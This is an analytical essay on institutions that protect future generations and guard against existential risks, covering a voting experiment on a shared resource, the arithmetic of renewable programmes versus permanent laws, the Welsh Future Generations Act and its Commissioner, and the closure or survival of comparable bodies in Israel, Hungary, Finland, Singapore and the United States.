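Players in the original game knew exactly how much they could take, but people who manage a real danger seldom know this. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) therefore ran the game again to test an uncertain limit. Half the groups knew that the pool would collapse if they took more than 40 units. The rest knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50.

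| | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that kept the pool, free choice | 17% | 23% |
| Groups that kept the pool, binding vote | 88% | 85% |

Voting worked about equally well in both cases, although the sample was small. Only 25 groups played under free choice, because so many pools were already empty.

Balmford and colleagues also separated the two effects of voting, which are changing how people behave and overruling extreme choices. They took the choices of people who had played without a vote and calculated what would have happened if the median had applied to everyone. With a known limit, this raised the simulated success rate from 19 to 33 per cent, while real voting achieved 90 per cent, so most of the gain came from people behaving better. With an uncertain limit, it raised the rate from 8 to 56 per cent, and real voting achieved 78 per cent. People's choices were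 more spread out when they were unsure of the limit, and most of the gain came from overruling the extremes.

A range of 30 to 50 is still mild uncertainty. The players all agreed that a limit existed, roughly where it was, and what would happen if they crossed it. People disagree about all three when the risk is an engineered virus or advanced AI. The players could also see the pool, and each group learned whether the previous one had kept it full. With existential risks, years of luck can look just like years of good protection.

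The games also depended on a cooperative majority. Five selfish players would have voted to take everything, because restraint in the game never benefits the people who exercise it. Most Americans favour disaster prevention in surveys, which suggests that such a majority may exist for storms and floods, but the players gave up well under a dollar. They also voted directly, and Balmford and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which electing representatives reduced cooperation.

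Evidence from real countries is mixed. Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and found that more democratic ones tend to have more sustainable energy policies, though the comparison cannot establish cause. Balmford and colleagues point out that progress on climate change has been slow even though democracy is fairly common.

Each vote in the game bound only the generation that cast it, and the next five people could vote to empty the pool. So the experiments support rules that bind everyone in a generation over voluntary restraint, but they do not show that one generation should bind the next. Someone who favours persuasion could cite them, since all 20 voting pools in the first experiment survived with each generation deciding anew. But those decisions were unusually easy to get, because the question came up automatically in every round and the players had nothing else to deal with.

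### Why a law outlasts the mood that passed it

Legislators always have other things to deal with, so a programme that needs renewing can lapse without anyone arguing against it. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 35 want a programme to continue, 15 want to end it and 50 do not much care. If the programme expires this year, its supporters have to draft a bill, find time for it on a crowded agenda and win over at least 16 of the indifferent members. A quarrel about something else in the last week before the deadline could be enough to make them fail.

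If the programme rests on a permanent statute, its 15 opponents need a bill, a place on the agenda and 36 more votes to end it. Opinion in the chamber is the same with or without the statute. Whether the programme survives depends on which side has to act, because indifferent members will seldom give up time for either.

This protection works against inattention but much less well against determined opponents. A new government that opposes the rule and has a majority can make repeal a top priority.

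### What continuity is worth

Embedding can greatly improve the odds of an unbroken decade, but a lapsed programme can also come back, so the total time in force matters too. Suppose a protective programme has an 80 per cent chance of renewal in each of ten independent budget cycles, and a law with the same content has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one. (These numbers are invented.)

The chance of ten cycles without a gap is then 0.11 for the programme and 0.60 for the law.

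Now suppose that legislators can revive a lapsed programme in the next cycle, again with an 80 per cent chance, but that a repealed law never returns. The programme is then in force for an average of 8 cycles out of 10, and the law for 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰, or about 7.6. The law is far better at avoiding gaps, but it gives slightly less protection in total because repeal is permanent.

Which of these matters more depends on how dangerous a gap is. Suppose that disaster can strike only in a cycle without protection, and vary the chance that it does:

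| Chance of disaster in each unprotected cycle | Disaster within ten cycles, renewed programme | Disaster within ten cycles, law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 65% | 37% |
| 100% | 89% | 40% |

The two arrangements are about equally safe when the chance of catastrophe during a gap is 8 per cent. Below that, the renewed programme is slightly safer. Above it, the law is safer, and much safer where a single gap would probably be fatal. A one-year break in a search for large asteroids adds little danger, because an impact in any given year is so unlikely. A gap in containment at a laboratory that holds a virus capable of spreading worldwide is far more dangerous, and belongs much closer to the bottom of the table. Whether protection must be continuous therefore depends on the chance that an existential catastrophe happens during a gap, as well as on the enormous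 harm it would do.

Changing the assumptions can favour either the law or the programme. If a repealed law has a 20 per cent chance of returning in each later cycle, the law's average rises to 8.6 cycles and it beats the programme on both measures. The law also gains if gaps do lasting damage, which they may, since skilled staff find other jobs and stored samples spoil. But real budget decisions are not independent. A supportive government may renew the programme several times in a row, so the chance of ten unbroken cycles is probably higher than 11 per cent.

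The calculation also assumes that the law is already in force, but campaigners first have to get it passed. Suppose they give up the renewable programme to fight for the law, and are left with nothing if they lose. They need at least an 18 per cent chance of winning (0.107 divided by 0.599) to improve the odds of ten unbroken cycles. If they care about the average number of cycles, the law is the worse choice even if it is certain to pass, because it averages 7.6 cycles and the programme averages 8.

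A lost vote is seldom final, however. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, compared American municipalities that had narrowly passed or narrowly rejected a measure to conserve land. Those that rejected it later held about 0.5 more such referendums than those that passed it. Land conservation is a familiar and popular cause, and supporters of a law against a danger nobody has seen might find it harder to regroup. They would risk less by keeping the yearly programme going until the law had passed.

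## A statutory duty with a commissioner: Wales since 2015

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the needs of people not yet born, and it created a commissioner to advise and encourage those bodies. The Act deals with sustainable development rather than catastrophe.

### What public bodies have to do

The Act covers 55 public bodies, according to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing for the Welsh Parliament (the Senedd). They include the Welsh ministers, local councils, health boards, fire services, the National Library and the tax authority. The Act does not bind private companies or charities.

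Each body must work towards seven goals. They describe a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. These are so broad that it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to pursue one. "A resilient Wales", for example, has healthy ecosystems and the capacity to adapt to change. The working part of the Act is a series of tasks for each body:

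1. Set and publish objectives "designed to maximise its contribution" to every goal.
2. Publish a statement that explains the choice, lists the steps to be taken, gives expected dates and describes how the body will find money for the steps each year.
3. Take "all reasonable steps" to meet the objectives.
4. Report on progress every year and review the objectives.

Throughout, the body must take account of five "ways of working":

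- Long term: balancing short-term needs against the ability to meet later ones.
- Prevention: using resources to stop problems from occurring or getting worse.
- Integration: checking how an objective affects the seven goals and other bodies' plans.
- Collaboration: working with anyone who could help to meet the objectives.
- Involvement: including people who have an interest in the goals and who reflect the diversity of the population.

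A new government must also publish its objectives within six months of the election and a report on likely future trends within twelve. Even a party that never mentioned future generations in its campaign has to explain what it will do for them. But ministers choose the objectives themselves, so they can meet the deadline by listing things they already wanted to do.

Locally, 13 public services boards bring together councils, health boards, fire services and the environmental regulator. They assess well-being in their areas and write joint plans, but they cannot hold money or employ staff. Vale of Glamorgan Council complained that preparing these documents takes nearly half of each five-year cycle, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's review of the Act's first decade.

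### Who checks their work

The Auditor General for Wales must examine each public body covered by the Act at least once between elections. The auditors ask whether the body followed the five ways of working when it set its objectives and took steps to meet them. Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, and his officials told the committee that this was too narrow, because "we're really only looking at how they are setting objectives". They would prefer to examine more generally how bodies carry out the Act.

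The Welsh ministers appoint the Future Generations Commissioner for seven years. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker succeeded her. The Commissioner gives advice, carries out research, monitors progress and publishes a report with recommendations in the year before each election. The office's strongest power, in section 20 of the Act, is to investigate how well a public body is safeguarding the interests of future generations, and the body must take part and supply evidence. As Minnis recounts, Howe used this power twice, to review how public bodies buy goods and services (2020) and how the Welsh government applies the Act (2022).

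As Minnis writes, public bodies "must take all reasonable steps" to follow the recommendations from these reviews, but section 22 of the Act allows two exceptions. A body need not follow a recommendation if it is satisfied that it has a good reason not to, or if it decides to deal with the matter in another way. The body itself makes both judgements, so it is wrong to call the recommendations binding.

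Walker told the committee that bodies are "obliged to respond" to his recommendations but "not required to deliver" on them. The law is slightly stricter, because a body that doesn't follow a recommendation must offer a reason or an alternative. He called his post the "weakest type of Commissioner role" in Wales. The Welsh Language Commissioner, by contrast, can set legal standards and check that bodies meet them.

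### What a court could review

Most of the Act's duties are procedural: they govern how a body makes a decision but leave the result to that body. A judge can enforce these duties through judicial review, which tests whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. Caer Smyth of Cardiff University told the committee that at least two duties looked suitable for such a case, the duty to take account of the five ways of working and the duty to take account of the ministers' guidance. Courts have long accepted cases about similar duties in environmental law, such as the rules on assessing a development's impact.

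Suppose a health board that is short of money closes a diabetes prevention programme, and a group of patients goes to court. If the board never considered prevention, the judge could find the decision unlawful and tell the board to make it again. But the board would probably win if its papers discussed prevention, estimated the later cost of treatment and concluded that the programme was unaffordable this year. Even if the patients won, the board could reconsider properly and close the programme anyway.

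Several witnesses told the committee that nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision. Food Sense Wales, which works on food policy, cited failed attempts to use it in planning disputes over fast-food outlets. The wording of the duties is probably the main reason. The committee also found that public bodies generally meet the planning and reporting requirements, so they can usually show a judge the necessary documents. But the Auditor General found some that had given "little or no explicit consideration" to the Act. A claimant would have a better chance against one of those, but would first have to discover the failure and then pay for a lawyer, since the Commissioner has no power to bring the case instead.

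Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible for the Act, told the committee that withholding "legally enforceable rights against public bodies" was an "intentional policy choice". Jane Davidson, a former minister and one of the Act's original proponents, described the Act as a "constitutional framework" and opposed adding penalties. It is constitutional only in a loose sense, however, because it is an ordinary statute that a later Senedd could repeal.

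### How a proposal to protect prevention money fared

Prevention is one of the five ways of working, but Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee (2025) in November 2025 that public bodies often cut it first when money is short. His deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, said that when the office asked public bodies how much they spent on prevention, only the Welsh government had been able to answer, in 2017. Other bodies told the office that prevention budgets had fallen but could not say by how much. She also said that public bodies fund successful trials for a couple of years and then have no money to extend them. Jenny Rathbone, the committee's chair, said that spending on diabetes had risen by 38 per cent, yet she had seen few good examples of systematic efforts to reverse the disease in its early stages.

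Walker tried to change this through the report he had to publish before the 2026 election. In April 2025 he recommended that the government ring-fence money for prevention and increase it over time. The Auditor General's *No Time to Lose*, published the same month, was more flexible. It recommended that the government find out how much public bodies invested in prevention, encourage them to pool funds, and protect preventive spending at local level.

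The government rejected both recommendations. According to the committee, ministers argued that ring-fencing would limit local control of budgets, and that councils had repeatedly asked for fewer restrictions on their money. They also argued that prevention should influence every decision, which made it difficult to separate from other spending.

There is something in the second argument. A nurse who visits a patient with diabetes treats one illness and helps to prevent others, and an accountant would struggle to divide her salary between the two. The committee nevertheless rejected it. Walker's office had already agreed a definition of prevention with the government and had begun to work with finance directors on measuring the spending. (Some protection against extreme risks would be easier to label, since a stockpile of pandemic vaccine has an obvious purpose.)

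The law gave Walker little help in this dispute. His recommendation came from the regular report, not from a section 20 review, so ministers had no duty to follow it or find a reason not to. The Act mainly required them to take the report into account when they next set or revised their objectives. The committee, which had members from four parties, supported the Commissioner and the Auditor General, who had both identified the problem. In March 2026 it asked the next government to reconsider the Auditor General's proposal, but the money still had no legal protection.

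### What changed in ten years

The Auditor General concluded in *No Time to Lose* that the Act was "changing conversations" and influencing longer-term planning, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He singled out the health service as needing to improve. The committee reached a similar view. In the Senedd's statement *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), Rathbone said that bodies were "still reaching for short-term fixes". Walker was more positive about the direction of change, but called the Act "underpowered" and thought Wales was not on course to meet the seven goals.

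Some evidence favours the Act, but it is hard to interpret. Wales's infrastructure commission credited the Act with new teams and decision-making processes that give more weight to the long term. Some organisations the Act does not cover, including the Football Association of Wales and a building society, have adopted its ideas. But several witnesses, including Howe, acknowledged that it is difficult to prove the Act caused any particular decision. Wales cannot be compared with a version of itself without the law, and the pandemic and Brexit diverted public bodies from their long-term plans. The Auditor General had not assessed value for money and thought it might be impossible to do so.

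Tracking what public bodies have promised is a large job. Walker counted nearly 300 objectives and 2,200 steps, or about 40 steps for each body. Some objectives run for more than a decade and others for less than five years. Walker said this piecemeal approach made progress towards the objectives impossible to assess. He wanted a common framework for each sector and asked for a rule that bodies must send him their objectives, plans and annual reports, which the Act does not require.

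The commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, according to the economist Calvin Jones.

Few members of the public put pressure on these bodies either, because most people seem not to know about the law. The committee's staff consulted nearly 350 people and found that awareness was generally low, although participants liked the Act's aims once someone had explained them. A survey for the Commissioner found that nearly 80 per cent of respondents understood the Act at least fairly well, but it covered stakeholders, many of them probably public-sector staff. Davidson contrasted the low awareness in Wales with the interest abroad. Lord Bird tried to copy the Welsh model with a bill at Westminster, and campaigners have tried to do the same in New Zealand.

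A law that few people know about has few defenders, which makes it harder to embed. The Act may have survived partly because it also has few opponents. It costs little and can rarely stop a minister from doing anything, so a government would gain little by repealing it.

### Encouragement or enforcement

Witnesses to the committee were split fairly evenly over whether the Act needs stronger enforcement. The Welsh NHS Confederation, Natural Resources Wales and Public Health Wales were among those who preferred encouragement. They worried that stricter rules would replace cooperation with a concern for compliance. Davidson, Howe and the Auditor General also supported the emphasis on changing the culture of public bodies. Howe said that the threat of a section 20 review had sometimes been enough to make a body act.

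The critics answered that many bodies already complied without commitment. Climate Cymru, a campaign network, complained of "tick-box exercises". Peter Davies, a former commissioner for sustainable development, described bodies that meet the Act's requirements through a separate process while running their operations as before. The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, pointed out that the Act specifies no consequences for policies that fail to advance the goals. Wales Environment Link, an alliance of environmental groups, accepted that advice had been the right approach while the duties were new, but thought that this period was over.

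The critics have the stronger argument about results, since ten years of encouragement have not moved the health service far towards prevention. But enforcement might not do so either. A health board that feared legal action might hire a lawyer to improve its documents and still cut its diabetes programme. A stronger commissioner could also provoke politicians. Two academics reminded the committee that Israel had a commissioner who could delay legislation, and abolished the post after a single term.

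As a middle course, the committee asked the next government to consider letting the Commissioner bring legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's principles and goals. This would provide an expert claimant who knows when a body has ignored the law. But unless the Senedd also rewrote the duties, the Commissioner would probably face the same difficulty as any other claimant, because a body can lawfully consider the future and then decide against it. Howe had suggested a narrower power to apply to the courts when a body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review.

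Funding is a more immediate weakness. A section 20 review costs extra, and the office used to save for one by building up reserves. After a change in accounting rules, Walker could no longer keep reserves, so he depended on ministers to fund reviews that might criticise them. The change weakened the office's strongest power without a vote to do so. The committee called this "unacceptable" and proposed that the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner directly, in time for Walker's successor.

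### After the May 2026 election

The election brought the first change of governing party since the Act was passed. Labour had led every Welsh government since 1999, but in May 2026 the Senedd chose Rhun ap Iorwerth, the leader of Plaid Cymru, as First Minister. The duties and the Commissioner's post continued without a new vote, as embedding them in law is meant to ensure. That month, in the article *A Warning from the Future*, Walker (2026) urged the new government to choose long-term action over short-term fixes.

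The new ministers also had to decide whether to review the Act. The committee wanted a rapid review, with draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in force before the next election in 2030. The outgoing government had refused to commit to an evaluation, saying it could not bind its successor. Walker also had to take his recommendations, including the one on prevention money, to the new government. In *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), his office announced that it would ask for an updated response by 1 November.

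Walker began his first section 20 review in July 2026. It is only the third such review since the Act came into force. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) describes it as an investigation of how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy policy. Walker said that Wales would miss its renewable energy targets unless it sped up drastically, and that communities should get a fairer share of the benefits. He asked the public and experts for their views over the summer and planned to announce the review's precise focus in October.

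Meanwhile the commissioner used publicity, which requires no special power. In October, before a major announcement about the M4 motorway, he urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Emily Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). An earlier proposal for a relief road around Newport had already failed.

In November Walker called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres until Wales had national guidance and safeguards, according to Stephen Price's *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (2026). Wales had 154 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, the most in Great Britain outside London, and it has two zones that the British government has designated for AI development, according to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026). A countryside charity soon backed Walker and sought a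 pause until the centres' collective environmental impact had been fully assessed, according to Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (2026). Walker's call did not come from a completed section 20 review, so ministers have no duty under section 22 to follow it or to explain why they will not.

### Whether the Act has dealt with existential risk

There is no clear sign that the Welsh system has dealt with any existential risk as such. The committee's review of the first ten years does not mention the subject. Howe's two section 20 reviews covered purchasing and the government's own conduct, and Walker's covers energy.

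Climate change comes closest to an existential risk, since its worst cases could be a global catastrophe. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports that all 13 public services boards are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the 2025 report, which is one of the more concrete changes since then. But the assessments are meant to prepare local services and communities for the effects of climate change, not to prevent a worldwide collapse.

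The office now regularly addresses AI, and the *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has a chapter on it. The proposed pause, however, concerns planning permission for buildings. It could reduce computing in Wales, but a developer could build elsewhere, and the pause would not require anyone to make an AI system safer.

Nothing in the Act prevents a public body from working on extreme risks. Public Health Wales, for instance, could adopt an objective on engineered pandemics and justify it under the prevention principle. Under the goal of a globally responsible Wales, bodies are also meant to consider whether their actions may contribute to well-being outside Wales.

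In other respects the design favours more familiar problems. Ministers must report on "likely future trends", and a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year is not a likely trend. Public bodies must give dates for meeting their objectives and report progress annually, which is easier when the objective is to plant trees than when it is to prevent something that has never happened. The Welsh government also has no control over defence or foreign policy, so it can do little about nuclear war.

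The Senedd could amend the Act to make the trends report cover unlikely disasters too. Ministers would then have to describe those dangers, but under the present duties they could still decide that other objectives mattered more.

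## Why some offices for future generations survived and others did not

The Welsh Commissioner has outlasted a change of governing party, but its powers rarely let it stop a minister from acting. Israel and Hungary created more powerful commissioners, and both offices collapsed within about five years. Jones and colleagues argue that politicians soon get rid of any office strong enough to protect future people and tolerate only those too weak to do it. If they are right, establishing such an office in law will not protect it once it becomes effective.

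Five bodies allow a rough test of the claim: the Israeli and Hungarian offices, a committee of the Finnish parliament, a planning unit in Singapore's government, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on science and technology.

| Body | Legal basis | Powers | Budget | Main work | End or present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations, 2001–2006 | Amendment to the law that governs parliament | Opinions on bills, a place in committee debates, access to official information | Separate line in parliament's budget | Intervened on 273 matters, including 93 bills | Nobody filled the post after the first term |
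| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations, 2008–2012 | Ombudsman statute, backed by a constitutional right to a healthy environment | Investigating complaints, taking legal action, calling for a halt to damaging activity | Fell sharply with the merger | Over 200 substantive cases a year | A new constitution merged four commissioners into one |
| Finland: Committee for the Future, since 1993 | Standing committee of parliament | Advice only | Part of parliament's spending | Replies to the government's reports on the future, technology assessment | Still at work |
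| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures, since 2009 | Unit of the Prime Minister's Office, with no statute of its own | Advice and training | Part of that office's spending | Scenario planning, workshops for civil servants | Still at work |
| United States: OTA, 1972–1995 | Act of Congress | Advice only | About $22 million a year at the end | About 750 studies | Congress stopped the funding but left the act in place |

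The three advisory bodies did useful work. Finland's committee has 17 members from all parties, and the government has tended to adopt its responses to the official reports on the country's future. Singapore's centre teaches officials to look for weak early signs of unlikely but serious events. In their chapter on reforming institutions for the long term, John and MacAskill cite a 1990 survey in which 91 per cent of congressional staff rated OTA reports as useful or very useful, and an estimate that OTA's studies of synthetic fuels helped to save about $60 billion. OTA probably deserves only part of the credit for those savings, since falling oil prices in the 1980s would have weakened the case for synthetic fuels anyway.

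### What Israel's Commissioner could do to a bill

Accounts of the Israeli office disagree about its main power. Jones and colleagues write that the Commissioner had "an effective veto power". NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* attributes a similar view to the World Future Council, a campaigning organisation, but calls the veto informal. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) describes it as a power to delay.

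The law itself, the Knesset's *Knesset Law (Amendment No. 14)* (2001), contains no veto. The Knesset is Israel's parliament, and its staff had to send the Commissioner every bill. He chose the ones that mattered to future generations in any of 12 fields, including the environment, health, the economy and technology. The procedure then ran as follows:

1. The Commissioner told the Speaker which bills he had chosen, and the Speaker told the chairs of the committees responsible.
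2. The chair had to invite him to the committee's debate and agree a date that left him reasonable time to gather data and write an opinion.
3. A summary of his opinion went to the full Knesset along with the bill.
4. Members voted as they pleased.

Under section 34(e), the committee chair decides how much time is reasonable. The Commissioner could therefore ask for a delay, but a determined chair could keep it short. The law also does not let him introduce bills, although the Commission's own guide to its work, the Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations* (2016), says he could. He could only recommend legislation to members.

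The Commissioner still had some bargaining power. The guide's flow chart shows that if a committee agreed on changes with him beforehand, the bill could go to its final votes without a written opinion from him. A chair in a hurry might accept an amendment to save time and avoid public criticism. He could also demand documents from any body that Israel's public auditor inspected, unless a minister decided that releasing them would endanger security, foreign relations or public safety.

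Shlomo Shoham, a judge and the only person to hold the post, wrote in a passage the Foundation quotes that a commissioner could cause "uncomfortable delays" but risked "antagonism from all sides", so he used the power of delay rarely and only behind the scenes. But in November 2010 he told a Knesset committee that his office had not been one that held up laws, and that he would not mind losing the clause. The two statements are compatible if he never formally insisted on a delay.

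The term "veto" therefore misdescribes the law. "Informal veto" would be fair only when a delay was enough to kill a bill, such as one that had to pass before a session ended.

### How the offices closed

Israel's Commission ended because nobody appointed a second commissioner. Shoham's five-year term ran out in 2006, after an election brought in a new prime minister and a new Speaker. The law required the Speaker to appoint a successor between 90 and 30 days before the end of a term, but only "if at all possible", and it set no penalty for failing to. It also provided for a temporary substitute from the Commissioner's staff, but the Speaker had to choose that person too.

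By 30 October 2006 Avigdor Itzhaki, the chair of the governing coalition, wanted to speed up a bill to abolish the post of Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations. The Knesset's *Minutes No. 45 of the House Committee* (2006) already list Shoham as the former Commissioner. Four years later the law still provided for the post, but nobody held it, and the House Committee was debating another bill to abolish it. Moshe Gafni, one of the bill's two sponsors, pointed out that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post empty, and thought it should repeal the law. Five members of the Knesset later proposed a new commission in the *Future Generations Commission Bill* (2021).

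Hungary's government used a much more powerful legal tool, a new constitution, to replace its separate ombudsman for future generations. The Fidesz party could pass the constitution alone because it had won a two-thirds majority in 2010. A deputy to the single new ombudsman took over the work, with far weaker powers.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending, so they gave OTA no budget for the following year. They did not need to repeal the act that created it.

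The Israeli and American laws created these bodies but did not protect them from opponents. The Commission needed a new appointment every five years and OTA needed new funding every year, so opponents could close them by not appointing a commissioner or by leaving OTA out of the budget. A better law would let a commissioner stay until a successor took over, and would let someone else appoint the successor if the Speaker missed the deadline. These changes would not have protected the Hungarian office from a party that could replace the constitution.

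### Whether power shortens an office's life

A strong office plausibly provokes attempts to close it because it harms the interests of particular people, such as a minister whose bill stalls or a factory owner who has to stop polluting. Those people know exactly what they have lost, while most of the beneficiaries are unborn and the living ones may never hear of the office. Its opponents can wait for a new majority that had no part in creating it. Shoham gave much the same account of his own office. He said the attempts to close it began when the government changed, and arose from cases in which it had supported a long-term policy and hurt people with an interest in the matter.

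The five cases fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it. If power made no difference, the two strongest bodies would still have a 3 in 10 chance of both being among the three that closed. Their short lives are somewhat stronger evidence, because the chance that they would be the two shortest-lived is 1 in 10. But both calculations count Israel's office as strong. If it was instead an advisory body with some bargaining power, only Hungary's was strong, and the chances rise to 6 in 10 and 1 in 5. The five bodies are also not a random sample, since researchers write about the Israeli and Hungarian offices partly because of how they ended.

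Weak bodies have also closed. OTA could only advise, and its governing board had equal numbers from each party. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission had no power over ministers, who abolished it in 2010. Jones and colleagues think its criticism of the government probably contributed to the decision. Because no statute protected the commission, its abolition helped persuade Welsh politicians that their own commissioner needed one.

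A change of majority may be the better explanation, since one came before all three closures in the table and before the British one. Singapore's centre has never been through such a change, because the same party has governed since before the centre existed. Finland's committee has been through them repeatedly, and its survival is the most impressive of the five. It probably survived partly because parties hold seats on the committee in proportion to their seats in parliament, so a new majority takes over the largest share of it. The country also had an established tradition of studying the future, and the committee had public support from the start. With only one such case, nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

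The members who wanted to abolish Israel's post objected to its public standing more than to its formal powers. In the Knesset's *Minutes No. 127 of the House Committee* (2010), Yariv Levin, Gafni's co-sponsor, said he was happy to receive data about the future from the Knesset's own research centre, but objected to having an official tell members which choice was right for future generations. He said he could argue with another member as an equal, but not with "the Oracle of Delphi". He accepted that he could ignore the advice, but thought that disagreeing with such a figure would put him at a disadvantage in public debate. Gafni disliked even the job title, *netziv*, which reminded him of British rule, and complained that members already had to worry about legal advisers, the public auditor and the Supreme Court.

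Their opponents replied that the research centre only answered members' questions, whereas a commissioner could raise a danger nobody had asked about. Nitzan Horowitz offered several concessions, including a smaller staff and a chance for each new Knesset to replace the commissioner. Rachel Adatto, whose Kadima party backed abolition, said the post had been useful in 2001 but members now considered the environment without it.

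If public standing was the real grievance, removing the power of delay would not have been enough. In *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, Tremmel (2021) proposes that offices for future generations should be able to initiate legislation but not delay or prevent it, which he thinks would make them democratically legitimate. Elected members would keep the final say, but Levin would still have had to explain in public why he was voting against a bill from the office that officially represented future generations.

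### What survival is worth

A body can also survive because it bothers nobody. Jones and colleagues note that the head of Singapore's civil service has praised the centre warmly, but he did so in introductions to its own annual reports. Finland's government may readily adopt the committee's comments because they seldom require it to spend much. These bodies may still be useful, but their age is not a measure of their success.

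Short-lived offices may achieve a good deal. By Shoham's count, his office produced 145 position papers and opinions and 73 recommendations on legislation in five years. He said it had started the Knesset's work on raising the retirement age, and that Israel's example had led Hungary to create its own commissioner. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the 93 bills on which he intervened became better laws, or about 23. A milder body that improved one law every two years would need 46 years to match that. The improved laws would also stay in force after the office closed, unless repealed.

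How much an office's survival matters for existential risk therefore depends on what the office does. An office that persuades parliament to pass a good law on dangerous laboratories has done much of its work once the law takes effect, but one that watches for new dangers provides protection only while it is open.

None of the five had extinction as its main subject. The notes to the Israeli law mentioned genetic engineering, but Shoham said foreign affairs and security were outside his remit, which would have excluded nuclear war. OTA came closer with a 1979 study of the effects of nuclear war.

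### Research institutes, futures assemblies and an upper house

John and MacAskill accept that strong offices are too vulnerable for now. They recommend starting with bodies that have only "soft" power, meaning influence without the right to block anything, and building towards stronger ones over decades or centuries. Three of their proposals would create new bodies. (A fourth, posterity impact statements, would make officials assess the long-term effects of proposed laws.)

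The most modest proposal is a set of research institutes inside government. They would track long-term trends, summarize research for legislators, analyse the expected effects of policies and point out important issues that politicians were ignoring. To keep the institutes independent, professional associations might choose the researchers, and each institute would set its own agenda. The legislature might also have to read the reports and respond.

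A research body of the sort John and MacAskill have in mind would probably meet less resistance than another commissioner. Levin wanted data without opinions, and he even supported letting the Knesset's research centre start inquiries on its own initiative. But the US Office of Technology Assessment was such a body, and Congress defunded it despite its good reputation among congressional staff.

A futures assembly would be a permanent body of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot, who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Members would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's, call on experts and choose their own subjects. Because they would not run for office or raise campaign money, they would have less reason to favour quick results. No government has created such a body. The nearest precedents are temporary assemblies that answered set questions. Ireland's,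 established in 2016, led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion, and also influenced the country's climate plan. This shows that politicians will sometimes act on citizens' advice when they chose the question, but they may be less receptive to a permanent assembly that keeps raising questions they would rather avoid.

The boldest proposal is an upper house of parliament devoted to future generations. Bills would need the approval of both houses, so it would have the real veto that Israel's Commissioner lacked. Its members would be chosen by lottery, with some places reserved for experts, and an independent body would help set measurable long-term targets for them.

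Members' pensions would depend on results. Decades later, either officials would check how well the house had met its targets, or the upper house of that time would judge its predecessors and set their pensions. Its own successors would judge it in turn, which is meant to give the members of every house a reason to look ahead.

The pension scheme has a time-inconsistency problem, because members would have to believe that a government several decades away would still pay generously for decisions made before it took office. A later parliament could cut the pensions or abolish the house, and members who expected this would have little reason to plan for the long term. An upper house would also make the kind of enemies that John and MacAskill think destroyed the Israeli and Hungarian offices. They call the idea speculative and say it would need a more long-term political culture than any country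 now has.

### Who would control these bodies

In 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel criticized a draft of these proposals using public choice theory, which assumes that officials and politicians pursue their own interests much as people do in markets. On this view, interest groups will try to capture any new public body. Riedel asked how the research institutes would keep such groups out, and why government should do the work itself when universities could do it with grants. He also asked what would make a citizens' assembly serve future people. Its members would have instructions to do so, but nobody would enforce them, and future people could not complain.

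John replied that governments already receive more expert advice than they can absorb and need a small number of sources they trust. An official institute with close links to legislators could fill that role more easily than a university. He suggested preventing capture by choosing researchers by lot or through professional associations, and by replacing senior staff often.

These safeguards would help, but they have drawbacks. Professional associations have their own interests, so an association of virologists might be reluctant to choose a researcher who wanted to close virology laboratories. Frequent replacement makes it harder for lobbyists to build relationships, but it also removes people just as they become expert, and their replacements depend more on whoever briefs them.

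John said that most people already care somewhat about future generations, and that choosing assembly members by lottery would remove the election and party pressures that stop politicians from acting on that concern. He added, more tentatively, that members would expect to live well beyond the usual political horizon of two to five years. That may give them a selfish reason to prevent a pandemic in 2050, but it gives them no such reason to care about the year 2300.

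A contributor to *Evaluation of Longtermist Institutional Reform* proposes another safeguard, which is to make one identifiable agency responsible for enforcing impact statements, so that the government can dismiss its head if the agency's judgements are unreasonable. This makes the agency accountable, but a minister could use the same power to remove someone whose judgements were merely inconvenient.

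Even a body that no interest group had captured would have to decide what to aim for. Levin used the example of a railway to Eilat, in the far south of Israel. Researchers can estimate its cost and how much freight it might carry, but people who agree on those figures can still disagree about whether to build it because their priorities differ. Preventing human extinction is an easier case, since nearly everyone agrees on the aim, but people would still disagree about how much to spend on it and which technologies to restrict.

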